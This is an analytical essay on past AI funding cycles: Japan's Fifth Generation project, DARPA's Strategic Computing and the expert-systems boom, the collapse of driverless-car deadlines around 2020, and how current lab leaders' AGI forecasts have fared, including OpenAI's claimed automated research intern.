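After that, MITI increased the budget at each stage. Near the end of the ten years, it added an eleventh, costing 3.6 billion yen, to test and improve the prototype. It then paid for a two-year follow-on project, which ended in March 1995, to spread the technology. By then the project had still not produced the translator or the dictation system that were among its 1981 targets. MITI's partners at JIPDEC wrote only that the project had achieved its objectives "to a certain extent".

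Funding for logic machines stopped in 1995, but the project had always had an end date and lasted longer than planned. MITI doesn't seem to have cited the missing translator or any other failure as a reason for stopping. Ordinary processors were improving so quickly that MITI would have had good reason not to build another generation of logic machines even if every application had worked.

MITI's next large computing programme, Real World Computing, ran from 1992 to 2001 with a budget of roughly the same size. Its researchers worked on neural networks, pattern recognition, and parallel and optical computers. They wanted machines to handle speech, images and incomplete information, which ICOT's logic programs had handled poorly. The programme moved money from one kind of AI to another, as some Japanese officials had wanted for years. In 1985, three years after ICOT opened, the Science and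 Technology Agency had proposed a "sixth generation" programme to deal with the human side of computing.

In 1984 the AI researcher Drew McDermott described a worst case to an American AI conference, in which the Fifth Generation would go nowhere and the Japanese government would "immediately" get out of computing. He was about half right about the project, but the government stayed in computing. MITI started another ten-year programme before it had finished paying for the Fifth Generation.

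## Strategic Computing and the expert-systems industry

Fear of Japan's Fifth Generation project helped DARPA, the American military's research agency, win money from Congress in 1983 for the Strategic Computing Initiative, a ten-year programme of military AI. In the same years, American companies spent heavily on expert systems, encouraged by one whose owner said it saved tens of millions of dollars a year. By 1988, both the initiative and the companies' investment were in trouble. But DARPA's best-known project was passing its tests when the agency dropped it, and the most famous commercial expert system still worked.

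### What DARPA promised

DARPA's plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983), proposed computers with "human-like" abilities to plan and reason. DARPA gave an example of the rigid software it wanted to replace. When four aircraft flew apart, a radar tracking them aimed at the middle of the group and lost all of them. Programmers needed several days to write a solution and fly it out to the radar crews.

DARPA chose three applications. Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology*, a review of a history of the programme, notes that there was one to appeal to each military service:

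- The Army would get an **autonomous land vehicle**, which DARPA imagined scouting up to 50 km across country and driving at up to 60 km/h.
- The Air Force would get a **pilot's associate**, a group of expert systems to take over routine chores in the cockpit and warn of faults.
- The Navy would get a **battle-management system** to help the commanders of an aircraft-carrier group.

DARPA estimated that the first five years of Strategic Computing would cost about $600 million and did not set budgets for later years. The whole programme cost about $1 billion over ten years.

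The land vehicle needed computers far beyond those of 1983:

| | Systems in 1983 | Needed for the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Rules in an expert system | About 2,000 | About 6,500 |
| Rules applied per second | 50 to 100 | 7,000 |
| Instructions per second | 30 to 40 million | 10 to 100 billion, for vision |

These machines also had to fit into 15 cubic feet and run on less than a kilowatt.

Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, insisted on applications with target dates. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* quotes a reconstruction of his reasoning, in which outsiders would see little value in a general "technology base" unless they knew what it would do for a commander, and by when. These targets made the programme much easier to check than the open-ended grants of the 1960s.

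### Teaching a vehicle to follow a road

Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002), which DARPA commissioned and then stopped funding, is the fullest account of the programme. Clinton Kelly, who ran the vehicle project, asked vision researchers what schedule they thought reasonable, found their answers too cautious and "sort of added twenty percent". They objected, and he settled for something in between.

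In August 1984 the aerospace company Martin Marietta won a $10.6 million contract to build the vehicle. It was an eight-wheeled fibreglass box, ten feet high, with racks of computers and an air conditioner inside. For the first test, it followed the road like this:

1. A video camera on the front filmed the road.
2. A vision program found the edges of the road in each image.
3. From the edges, it calculated a series of points along the middle of the road.
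4. A second program compared these points with earlier ones. If they looked unreliable, it used stored data instead.
5. The second program then plotted a path, and a third steered the vehicle back towards it whenever it drifted.

Martin Marietta tested the vehicle near Denver:

| Date | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May 1985 | Follow 1 km of fairly straight road, using vision for at least 75% of it | Covered 1,016 metres in 1,060 seconds, 86% of the way by vision |
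| November 1985 | Drive at 10 km/h on a straight road and 3 km/h round a sharp bend, then turn round and return | Passed |
| Summer 1987 | Cross open country on a route it had chosen from a digital map | Drove round gullies, bushes and rocks |
| November 1987 | Average 10 km/h, reach 20 km/h and avoid obstacles | Averaged 14 km/h, reached 20 km/h and steered round plastic bins |

The first run was at a slow walking pace, but DARPA claimed it was 100 times faster than any earlier autonomous vehicle. The National Academies' *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002) credits the project with the next major advance in outdoor robot driving.

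The tests made the vehicle look more capable than it was. Shadows, patches of new asphalt and sunlight glinting off pebbles confused it. Its first road-following method had worked in the laboratory, but outdoors it sometimes calculated that the road had folded back under itself. The replacement worked only on flat ground. A third method handled hills but not bends, and a fourth handled both but ran too slowly on the onboard computers.

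DARPA had expected the vehicle's needs to "pull" new research along. But it signed some of the research contracts after the first road test, so Martin Marietta's engineers had to begin with equipment they could buy. Later they avoided risky new methods because a public failure would have been embarrassing. Roland and Shiman conclude that the project stifled the technology it should have encouraged.

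### Why DARPA cancelled a vehicle that passed its tests

On 6 November 1987, the day after the last successful demonstration, a panel of DARPA officials and researchers visited the test site. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon University praised Martin Marietta's work but called the project "too much demo-driven". DARPA dropped the remaining milestones and offered the vehicle to researchers for experiments. Few wanted it, and keeping it running cost $3 million to $4 million a year.

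The Army had shown little interest either. One officer complained that such a big, slow, white vehicle would be an easy target. DARPA cancelled the project in April 1988, a few days after Kelly left the agency.

The Navy's system did much better because the Navy wanted it. DARPA's contractors tested versions of it next to the Pacific Fleet's headquarters, using the data the staff received, and changed it when officers asked. By 1987 one part of it could do a job in 90 minutes that took the staff 15 hours, and the Navy used it routinely to monitor its ships' readiness.

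Strategic Computing was also short of money. Roland and Shiman give these figures:

| Fiscal year | Original plan | Available or spent |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | $95 million | $68 million |
| 1986 | $150 million | $104 million |
| 1987 | $150 million | $102 million |
| 1988 | $150 million | $132 million |

Much of Strategic Computing's funding gap in 1985 came from moving research on advanced chips to the missile-defence programme. The next year's cuts had more to do with the federal deficit. The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act of December 1985 forced automatic spending cuts, and President Reagan protected missile defence and military personnel, so other defence programmes lost more. Carnegie Mellon had planned to build up to five experimental vehicles and built one.

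Congress made these cuts for reasons unrelated to how well the AI worked. The cuts also don't explain why AI's share of DARPA's computing money began to shrink just as the programme's budget peaked in 1988.

Jacob Schwartz, a mathematician from New York University, had taken over the computing office in November 1987. He thought DARPA should behave like a surfer waiting for a good wave, rather than a swimmer fighting the current. He saw a wave coming in parallel computers, but not in AI. He compared trying to reach AI with a crash programme to rowing to the Moon, because he thought computers were still too slow and the field needed new ideas that money alone could not produce.

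Schwartz cut the office's spending on AI and robotics from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989. When Carnegie Mellon's researchers showed him three years of measured progress in speech recognition, driving and language, he told them he saw no new ideas. One of them concluded they would have got an "F" whatever they did. Schwartz still gave more money to speech recognition and to the university's experimental vehicle.

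Craig Fields, a senior DARPA official who had helped recruit Schwartz, pressed him to cut further. Fields later restored much of the 1991 budget for basic AI research. In the early 1990s, DARPA also started new projects on driverless military vehicles, this time with the Army paying part of the cost. The cut to AI funding was serious, but milder than the cut to machine translation after 1966.

A new plan for the programme in 1989 moved machine intelligence from its own level in the diagram of goals to a listing under software. Roland and Shiman, quoted in Communications of the ACM, conclude that DARPA's leaders "elected simply to sweep Strategic Computing under the carpet". The agency turned to high-performance computing, and fast arithmetic replaced reasoning as the main goal.

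### How XCON configured a computer

The private boom in expert systems followed a more modest example. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) sold its VAX computers in many combinations, and its staff had to check that each order included everything needed to build a working machine. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon designed XCON, also known as R1, to turn a customer's requirements into a design for the factory. The first version had 480 rules, written in a language that other researchers had developed with DARPA money.

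Programs like XCON start from the facts and apply whichever rules fit. Here is a simplified example with three invented rules:

1. If the order has a disk drive but no controller for it, add a controller.
2. If a controller has no slot and a cabinet has a free one, put the controller there.
3. If a controller has no slot and every cabinet is full, add a cabinet.

Suppose a customer orders a disk drive for a computer whose only cabinet is full. At first only rule 1 fits, so the program adds a controller. Rule 3 now fits, so the program adds a cabinet. That creates a free slot, so rule 2 fits and the program puts the controller in the slot. No rule fits any more, and the design is complete.

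The main attraction of the method was that nobody had to write a procedure for this particular order. Problems began when the products changed. If DEC introduced a disk drive with a built-in controller, rule 1 would add an unnecessary part. Somebody had to notice the error, correct the rule, and check whether the correction affected other rules. Most of the 114,960 possible pairs among 480 rules are unrelated, but a programmer has to know which ones aren't.

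By its own estimate, DEC saved more than $40 million a year with XCON and a related system, and magazines reported that XCON had cut months from delivery times. DEC kept investing in expert systems and had 40 in use by 1988, according to a textbook that Muehlhauser quotes.

### Selling expert systems and Lisp machines

Edward Feigenbaum's group at Stanford showed how to turn one expert system into a product for many customers. Its program Mycin diagnosed blood infections. The researchers removed the medical rules, leaving a general program called Emycin that could apply rules from other fields. Knowledge engineers interviewed a specialist, wrote down rules, tried them on test cases and went back to the specialist when the program made a mistake. Feigenbaum claimed that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a professional's decisions.

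Start-ups sold similar software, along with advice on using it. Peter Hart, who had moved into expert systems when money for the Stanford Research Institute's robot project ran out, co-founded a start-up in 1983. He recalled that a new one seemed to appear every week. XCON's designer also started a company. According to the textbook Muehlhauser quotes, the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

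Other companies sold hardware. Many AI programs used Lisp, which ran slowly on ordinary computers because it checks data types and automatically frees unused memory while a program runs. Two companies that came out of MIT sold expensive workstations with processors designed for Lisp.

Lisp machines were worth their price only while ordinary computers ran Lisp much more slowly. In the usual account, their market collapsed in 1987, when companies such as Sun Microsystems were selling much cheaper general-purpose workstations that ran Lisp well enough. Even a buyer who was still enthusiastic about AI could have no reason to buy a Lisp machine.

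Most of these companies were selling useful tools for narrow jobs, not human-level machines. A 1984 *Fortune* article, quoted by Muehlhauser, argued that expert systems showed fewer signs of intelligence than some code-breaking programs of the Second World War. One big exception was Cyc, a project led by the AI researcher Doug Lenat and funded by an industrial consortium. Lenat wanted to give a computer enough everyday knowledge to learn the rest by reading, and estimated that entering that knowledge would take about 2,000 person-years.

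### The 1984 panel on an "AI winter"

In 1984 the American AI society discussed the risk of a collapse at its annual meeting in Austin, Texas. McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues (1985), in *The Dark Ages of AI*, published the transcript:

| Speaker | What he expected |
|---|---|
| Drew McDermott, Yale | Described a complete collapse as the worst case, but thought it unlikely |
| Mitch Waldrop, *Science* magazine | Sensational press coverage would blow over, but public fears about computers deserved an answer |
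| Roger Schank, Yale | Big companies would be disappointed and turn the government against AI |
| Ron Ohlander, DARPA | Some hardware and expert-system companies would fail, but government funding would continue and probably grow |
| B. Chandrasekaran, Ohio State | An "AI dusk", with a smaller but less fragile boom |
| John McDermott, Carnegie Mellon | Disappointed customers would learn what AI could do and keep supporting it |

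In Drew McDermott's worst case, DARPA's programme would collapse within five years because its vehicles "fail to roll". Every start-up would go under, big companies would lose interest, and researchers would rename their projects to keep their funding. McDermott said some people already called this the "AI Winter". The term was a play on "nuclear winter", the idea that smoke from a nuclear war would cool the planet.

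*AI winter* (2021) attributes the warning to Schank and Marvin Minsky, but Minsky was not on the panel. Waldrop mentioned meeting Minsky at a seminar in New York state earlier that week, which may have caused the confusion. *AI winter* also describes pessimism spreading from researchers to the press and then to funders, but Schank called the press "completely and utterly irrelevant".

Schank worried about large companies staffing AI groups with people with little training. When those groups disappointed their employers, he expected company presidents to complain to senior Defense Department officials. An audience member from a large company said that its four-person AI group knew "very little" about AI, but promised Schank that the group would still be there in two years. Schank was right about the poorly trained groups, though there is little sign that their employers' complaints caused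 DARPA's cuts.

Someone else asked for examples of successful expert systems other than XCON. John McDermott, who had designed XCON, named several but couldn't say how much money they saved or how widely their owners used them. Customers were buying the technology largely because of one example, XCON.

Drew McDermott came close to describing the later collapse, but he was wrong about the trigger, because the vehicles did roll. Ohlander correctly predicted that some companies would fail, but he was wrong about government support for AI. He also told the audience that Strategic Computing would never have started without Cooper's enthusiasm. Cooper left DARPA the following July.

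### Who could afford to maintain the rules

By 1989, DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems. If each cost a round $100,000 a year in pay and overheads, the total would have been $5.9 million a year, or about 15% of the savings DEC claimed, so the work was still well worth doing.

Most customers were in a worse position. The chemical company DuPont had 100 expert systems that together saved about $10 million a year, according to Muehlhauser's textbook figures. Each system therefore saved an average of about $100,000 a year, roughly the cost of one specialist, and could pay for itself only if it needed very little maintenance. Expert systems appealed to companies as a replacement for scarce and expensive experts, but many companies then had to hire AI specialists, who were also scarce and expensive, to maintain them.

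This is the main explanation Communications of the ACM gives for the industry's decline. Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Both began as bold ideas of disputed practicality, and start-ups with university connections sold both. But relational databases became a standard part of corporate computing and made companies such as Oracle rich.

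The software business declined more gradually than the Lisp-machine makers did. *AI winter* dates the start of the industry's collapse to 1987, but the textbook puts the industry's sales in the billions in 1988. Mentions of expert systems in Google's collection of digitised books peaked in the late 1980s and fell steeply in the 1990s.

### Public and private money

The government and the companies had different reasons for spending less:

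| | DARPA | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| What did the promoters promise, and by when? | Three military systems, with regular tests, as part of a ten-year programme | Narrow programs that would save money, with no common deadline |
| Could the people paying see that the promise had failed? | The vehicle passed its tests, but machine intelligence was clearly still distant by 1989 | Yes, if they compared the savings with the cost of maintenance |
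| Did the funder cite the failure? | Schwartz cited a lack of new ideas and slow computers, not a missed date | There was no single decision to explain |
| What else would explain the cut? | A new director, federal budget cuts and an Army that did not want the vehicle | Cheaper workstations and a shortage of AI specialists |

At DARPA, the change of leadership looks like the main cause. Missed milestones don't account for the end of the vehicle project, and AI lost ground in the year the programme's budget peaked, which the deficit law can't explain. Another director might have seen the same results in 1987 and carried on. Disappointment still mattered, because Congress was pressing DARPA for results by the late 1980s, and a programme that had promised human-like reasoning was hard to defend with a vehicle that could steer around plastic bins.

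Missed promises explain more of the private decline. Many expert systems did the jobs they were built for but cost too much to maintain, so they did not deliver the promised economic benefits. Cheaper workstations were a separate problem. They hurt the companies selling Lisp machines but should have helped those selling software, whose customers could now run it on less expensive computers.

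## Driverless cars promised for 2020

In 1987 DARPA's land vehicle could steer round plastic bins near Denver. Thirty years later, some of the world's largest companies were telling investors and customers that driverless cars would carry passengers through cities by about 2020, but those dates passed too. Investment in driverless cars peaked in 2021 and then fell, and Ford and General Motors (GM) abandoned projects that had cost them billions. Alphabet, Google's parent company, kept paying for its own project, Waymo, which was providing more than half a million driverless rides a week by November 2026.

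Of the six past cases, this one most resembles the current race to build AGI. The money was private, company leaders chose the dates, and the public could see in 2020 that taxis still had drivers.

### What the companies promised

Mitchell quotes a 2015 headline in *The Guardian*, "From 2020 you will become a permanent backseat driver", and a *Business Insider* forecast of 10 million self-driving cars on the road by 2020. Companies made promises of their own:

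- In August 2016 Ford announced a "high-volume, fully autonomous vehicle for ride sharing in 2021", in a press release that Electrek (2016) reproduced. The car would have no steering wheel or pedals, Fortune (2016) reported, but Ford wouldn't say how many it would build.
- In September 2016 John Zimmer, president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, wrote that "a fully autonomous fleet of cars will provide the majority of Lyft rides" within five years. According to IBTimes UK's *Lyft president predicts 'majority' of its rides will be in self-driving cars*, Zimmer also expected personal car ownership to be a thing of the past by 2025.
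- In November 2017 GM's president, Dan Ammann, told investors that if progress continued at its current rate, the company could launch driverless cars in 2019 "at large scale in the most complex environments", as SupplyChainBrain reported. AP added that the cars would have no human backup driver.
- In March 2018 Waymo promised to add "up to 20,000" electric Jaguars to its fleet "in the next few years". Waymo's *Meet our newest self-driving vehicle* (2018) calls this enough for about a million trips a day. Fortune (2018) gave the schedule as the first two years of a service starting in 2020.
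- In April 2019 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, who has since given dates for AGI as well, predicted "more than one million robotaxis on the road" within about a year. A robotaxi is a taxi that drives itself.

GM and Tesla also promised profits. Ammann said one driverless car could eventually bring in "several hundred thousands of dollars" over its life, compared with the $30,000 GM collected per vehicle on average, according to Insurance Journal's *GM Plans Fleets of Autonomous Robo-Taxis by 2019* (2017). Tesla estimated that a robotaxi would earn a gross profit of $30,000 a year. The Truth About Cars' *Horses and Guinea Pigs* (2019) quotes Musk as saying of some of the figures in the presentation, "We just randomly threw some numbers on there."

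None of the five companies met its deadline. In April 2025, five years after Musk's million robotaxis were due, Tesla was planning to start selling driverless rides in Austin with 10 to 20 cars (Mathews, 2025).

### Why the last part was hard

Driverless cars encounter lane markings, traffic lights and other drivers constantly, so engineers have many chances to get those right. Unusual situations are harder because there are many kinds and each is rare. In one case, a Waymo car was following a police officer's directions at an intersection when something briefly hid the officer, and the car ended up in a collision.

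An invented example shows how slowly driving experience removes this problem. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of unusual situation, each kind turns up once every 10 million miles on average, and engineers fix the software as soon as the fleet has met a situation once. Some unusual situation will then turn up about every 1,000 miles, and many of them will be new:

| Miles the fleet has driven | Kinds of situation it has never met | Average distance between new situations |
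|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 90% | 1,100 miles |
| 10 million | 37% | 2,700 miles |
| 50 million | 0.7% | 148,000 miles |

Driving ten times as far, from 1 million to 10 million miles, makes surprises only about two and a half times rarer. Real roads are worse, because some situations are much rarer than others and would still be turning up after 50 million miles. Even at the rate in the first row, 99 out of 100 ten-mile demonstrations would go without a surprise, so an investor who took a smooth ride in 2017 could easily have thought the work was nearly finished.

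Proving that the cars are safe takes longer still. About 1.2 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. A fleet that has killed nobody might be safer than that, or it might have been lucky. The following calculation gives the distance it must drive to make luck an unlikely explanation:

1. Call the human death rate p, which is 1.2 ÷ 100,000,000 per mile.
2. If the fleet were exactly as dangerous as human drivers, its chance of driving n miles without a death would be (1 − p)ⁿ, or very nearly e^(−pn).
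3. For 95% confidence, that chance must be no more than 5%. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, pn must be at least 3.
4. So n must be at least 3/p, which is 250 million miles.

Statisticians call this the rule of three: if something has not happened in n trials, its true rate is probably below 3/n. A thousand test cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would need five years to cover the required 250 million miles. If they caused one death over that distance, the 3 in the formula would rise to about 4.7 and the required distance to nearly 400 million miles.

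It is much harder to show that a fleet is slightly safer than human drivers. Over 5.6 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 67 deaths and a fleet 20% safer would cause about 54. Chance alone typically moves a count of 67 up or down by about 8, so a gap of 13 is only just large enough for 95% confidence.

Injuries are more common than deaths, so injury rates provide evidence of safety sooner. If human drivers had one injury-causing crash every million miles, 3 million miles without one would be enough evidence that driverless cars had fewer. Even so, a company that promised large fleets within two or three years was promising to deploy them before it could have shown that the cars rarely killed anyone.

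### Ford and GM leave

Ford committed $1 billion in 2017 to Argo AI, a start-up developing driverless cars, and Volkswagen later bought an equal share. In October 2022 Ford decided to close the company. Volkswagen then withdrew too, according to Fortune (2022), and AP (2022) reported that Ford took a $2.7 billion charge.

Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, explained the decision by saying that "profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale are a long way off". On its earnings call, Ford (2022) said the industry had spent more than $100 billion on Level 4 systems, which drive without human help within set limits, such as one city. Yet "no one has defined a profitable business model at scale", Ford said.

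GM bought Cruise, a driverless-car start-up, in 2016 and stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024. GM (2024) cited growing competition and the "considerable time and resources" needed to expand the business. Reuters' *GM to exit loss-making Cruise robotaxi business* (2024) puts GM's investment at more than $10 billion. Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled* cites company filings for an investment of $2.4 billion and gives more than $10 billion as Cruise's operating losses. Cruise had brought in less than $500 million in revenue. GM expected to save more than $1 billion a year by leaving, according to S&P Global's *General Motors plans to no longer fund Cruise’s robo-taxi development*.

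Both carmakers moved their effort to driver-assistance systems, which steer and brake but need a person to supervise. Customers were already buying these systems. GM offered its version on more than 20 models, and drivers were using it for over 10 million miles a month.

### Interest rates, an accident and a rival

The US Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate from near zero in March 2022 to more than 5% by the middle of 2023. Higher rates are especially bad for projects that pay off late. A profit of $100 million expected in ten years is worth about $82 million now to an investor who wants a return of 2% a year, but only $51 million to one who wants 7%.

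This probably made Ford's decision easier. It doesn't explain GM's well, because the Federal Reserve had been cutting rates for three months when GM left. Waymo raised $5.6 billion that year, according to Travolution's *Waymo raises $16 billion to deploy its autonomous taxis* (2026), even though rates were still far above their 2021 level.

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car also hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Three weeks later California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and Cruise halted driverless rides nationwide.

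The accident can't have affected Ford, which had closed Argo a year earlier. GM funded Cruise for another 14 months and did not give the accident as a reason for stopping. But the suspension kept Cruise's driverless cars off the road while Waymo expanded, which must have made the "increasingly competitive" market look worse. Transport Topics' *GM to Wind Down Robotaxi Operations Championed by CEO Barra* describes the business as "costly and full of reputational pitfalls".

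GM mentioned competition as a reason for leaving, and by December 2024 Waymo was selling driverless rides in several cities. GM was therefore leaving partly because another company had made the technology work, which makes it harder to attribute the exit to a failure of the technology.

Missed promises still explain more here than in most of the earlier cases. Ford closed Argo within a year of its own deadline and told investors that the road ahead was "very long". But neither Ford nor GM left just because it had missed a date. GM kept funding the work for five years after missing its 2019 target, and Ford still expected Level 4 cars to matter eventually. Both left when they judged that the remaining wait would cost more than they were willing to spend.

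### Alphabet keeps paying

In 2009, Google began the project that became Waymo. In March 2020, as the industry's deadlines were arriving, Waymo announced a $2.25 billion investment round, its first to include outside investors alongside Alphabet (Waymo, 2020). The total had reached $3 billion by May, according to Waymo's *T. Rowe Price, Perry Creek Capital, Fidelity, and others join first round* (2020).

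In February 2026 Waymo raised another $16 billion. The company was valued at $126 billion after the deal, according to Waymo's *Accelerating our global growth* (2026). Fortune (2026) noted that this was about four times the $30 billion analysts had estimated five years earlier. Outside investors led the round, but Bloomberg's *Waymo Raises $16 Billion From Alphabet and Others to Expand* (2026) reported that Alphabet would supply $13 billion, about four-fifths of the money. In October Waymo took on its first debt, borrowing $5 billion at a reported 5.25 percentage points above the benchmark rate (Dina, *‘Complement our equity financing with debt’*, 2026).

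Alphabet can afford to wait. *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that Alphabet's division for newer businesses, which includes Waymo, lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The division lost $5.50 for every dollar of revenue, but the loss was only about 5% of Alphabet's operating income of $40.6 billion.

Waymo has kept the capability part of its 2018 promise several years late, since its cars do drive passengers around cities with nobody at the wheel. It is still far from the scale it promised:

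| | Promised in 2018 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | Up to 20,000 | 4,488 |
| Trips a day | About 1 million | About 71,000 |
| Trips per car per day | 50 | About 16 |

The last row is the number of trips divided by the number of cars. The original plan assumed each car would make about three times as many trips as Waymo's cars make now, which may help explain why Waymo's division still loses so much money.

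Waymo's safety record is good. Over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers and 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injuries or worse, according to company figures reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). By the rule of three, it would take about 250 million miles without a death to show that Waymo's cars were less deadly than the average American driver. Waymo had only just driven that far, which helps explain why it relies on injuries.

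Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that these figures should be interpreted with care because Waymo keeps changing its cars and software, so some of the miles come from versions that no longer exist. Reimer also objects to calling the service autonomous, because remote staff can help when a car runs into trouble.

Waymo's driverless cars still have trouble with closed freeway lanes. On 5 November 2026, three of them drove into a construction closure on Route 101, south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to drive around Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. California barred the company's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides everywhere. It had stopped them once before, in May, and began restoring them in late July after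 making changes meant to fix the problem.

Later in November Waymo issued two recalls, which appear to cover its whole fleet (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). One concerned hand signals from police and other emergency workers, and a software update had already dealt with it. The other concerned closed freeway lanes, and the only remedy so far was to keep the cars off freeways. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) adds that federal regulators were asking why the cars kept passing stopped school buses, mostly after a software update meant to prevent it. Regulators were also investigating a January accident in which a Waymo car hit a child near a school.

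Investors don't seem to have been put off. In early December, Waymo was discussing an employee share sale that could value it at $140 billion, according to Fóri's *Alphabet* (2026).

Funders' patience probably explains most of how the companies fared after missing their dates. All of them were late, and Waymo, which has the richest and most patient owner, now leads. But GM was patient too, and funded Cruise for eight years. Waymo also had a long head start and never lost its permits the way Cruise did, so Alphabet may have kept funding it partly because it could see better results.

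### Money for the rest of AI

After the driverless-car deadlines had passed, Mitchell recalled Drew McDermott's worst case from 1984, in which the failure of autonomous vehicles would help bring down funding for all of AI. The damage did not spread to the rest of the field. OpenAI released ChatGPT five weeks after Ford announced that it was closing Argo, and in January 2023 Microsoft announced a new multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI. Investors could try a chatbot themselves and had little reason to judge it by Ford's cars. Alphabet, which was still covering Waymo's losses, more than doubled its quarterly capital spending, from $24 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $51.4 billion a year later, with most of the money going to computing infrastructure for AI.

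## AGI timelines from current lab leaders and their record so far

The heads of the leading AI companies have given dates for AGI, or for steps towards it, much as Ford and GM did for driverless cars. Most of the AI leaders' dates are still in the future. For the dates that have passed, forecasts about the technology have usually been more accurate than forecasts about its economic effects.

### What the leaders predicted

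The claims in the table come from OpenAI CEO Sam Altman, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei, xAI founder Elon Musk, and Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis. Cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quotes both of Musk's predictions in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026). Intelligibberish's *AI Prediction Scorecard* (2026) quotes Altman's forecast about agents, which first appeared on his blog. Amodei described "powerful AI" in an essay, and Anthropic later gave the White House a more specific date for it. Amodei made his forecast about code at the Council on Foreign Relations and his forecast about software engineers at the World Economic Forum in Davos, where Hassabis also spoke.

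| Speaker and date | Claim | Deadline | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, April 2024 | AI "smarter than any one human" | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Amodei, October 2024; Anthropic, March 2025 | "Powerful AI", smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields | 2026 at the earliest; then late 2026 or early 2027 | Open, with a few months left |
| Altman, January 2025 | AI agents may "join the workforce and materially change the output of companies" | End of 2025 | Agents arrived, but had little effect on most companies' output |
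| Amodei, March 2025 | AI is "writing 90 percent of the code" | June to September 2025 | Missed for the industry as a whole |
| Altman, October 2025 | OpenAI has an automated "research intern" | September 2026 | OpenAI declared it met |
| Altman, October 2025 | OpenAI has an automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Open |
| Amodei, January 2026 | AI does "most, maybe all" of what software engineers do | July 2026 to January 2027 | Open |
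| Hassabis, January 2026 | About a 50% chance of AGI | End of the decade | Open |
| Musk, 31 August 2026 | AI does "anything digital" at a superhuman level | End of 2027 | Open |

Altman's forecast about agents is hard to grade because "may" commits him to little. Intelligibberish gives it 4 out of 10 because some companies were using agents but, according to the research firm Gartner, 74% still struggled to get AI past the trial stage. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts it as a miss. Newport, in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, asks what went wrong, but a software developer commenting on the article thought the industry had "genuinely changed". Agents seem to have changed programming well before most other work.

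*2025 in AI predictions* also grades Amodei's forecast about code. Whether the forecast came true depends on whose code counts. AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs, but Amodei did not limit the forecast to them, and AI Forecast Ledger marks it as missed too. In the same talk, he said that AI might be writing essentially all code within twelve months, a deadline that passed in March 2026.

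Amodei's two open forecasts come due next, both by early 2027. Hassabis gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, so its absence then would not prove him wrong.

### OpenAI's research intern

Altman's claim about an AI research intern is easier to examine than most because he announced it eleven months before it was due and OpenAI published evidence when the date came. At the announcement, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said current models could handle tasks of roughly five hours, according to *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a ‘legitimate AI researcher’ by 2028*.

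The description of the intern changed over time. AI Productivity's *OpenAI's September 2026 Deadline for an AI Research Intern*, written six months before the deadline, describes a system that would run experiments autonomously and make small scientific discoveries. Heaven (2026), in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, also calls the intern "autonomous" and expects it to handle tasks that would take a person a few days. OpenAI declared the goal met on 6 September 2026 in *Research acceleration* (2026). It defined the intern as a system that does clearly specified research work "under human direction", including some tasks that would take a skilled researcher several days.

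The length of the tasks was therefore public well before the deadline, and OpenAI didn't shorten it. But in the September wording, "autonomous" had become "under human direction", which was an easier target. OpenAI may only have been making its meaning clearer, since interns normally have supervisors and some of the earlier wording was the journalists' own.

OpenAI's main evidence was about how its researchers worked:

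- By mid-August, agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour.
- The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and one in ten was using more than $7,000.
- The number of experiments per researcher was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, though the company also had much more computing power by then.
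- Researchers were asking colleagues for less technical help, and one team had stopped holding its help sessions.
- Agents succeeded at more of the tasks researchers gave them in July than in January. But over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention.

eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that the first figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. If ten researchers each work an eight-hour day, 3.1 means that their agents run for a total of 248 hours, including any time spent on approaches that fail.

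The intervention rate is closer to what the definition requires, and it is less impressive. It covers only tasks of up to one working day. OpenAI wrote that agents needed more steering as tasks became more complex, so they presumably need even more help with work that takes a few days. OpenAI also used an AI program to judge which tasks had succeeded, and excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes.

Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI set and defined the goal, took the measurements and graded the result, and that no outsider can check the work. Gear Live would rather judge by whether OpenAI starts releasing better models faster. This is a fair objection to OpenAI's claim that it "met" the goal, but OpenAI did publish figures that weaken its own case, and it warned that research as a whole would probably not speed up as much as the activity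 figures suggest.

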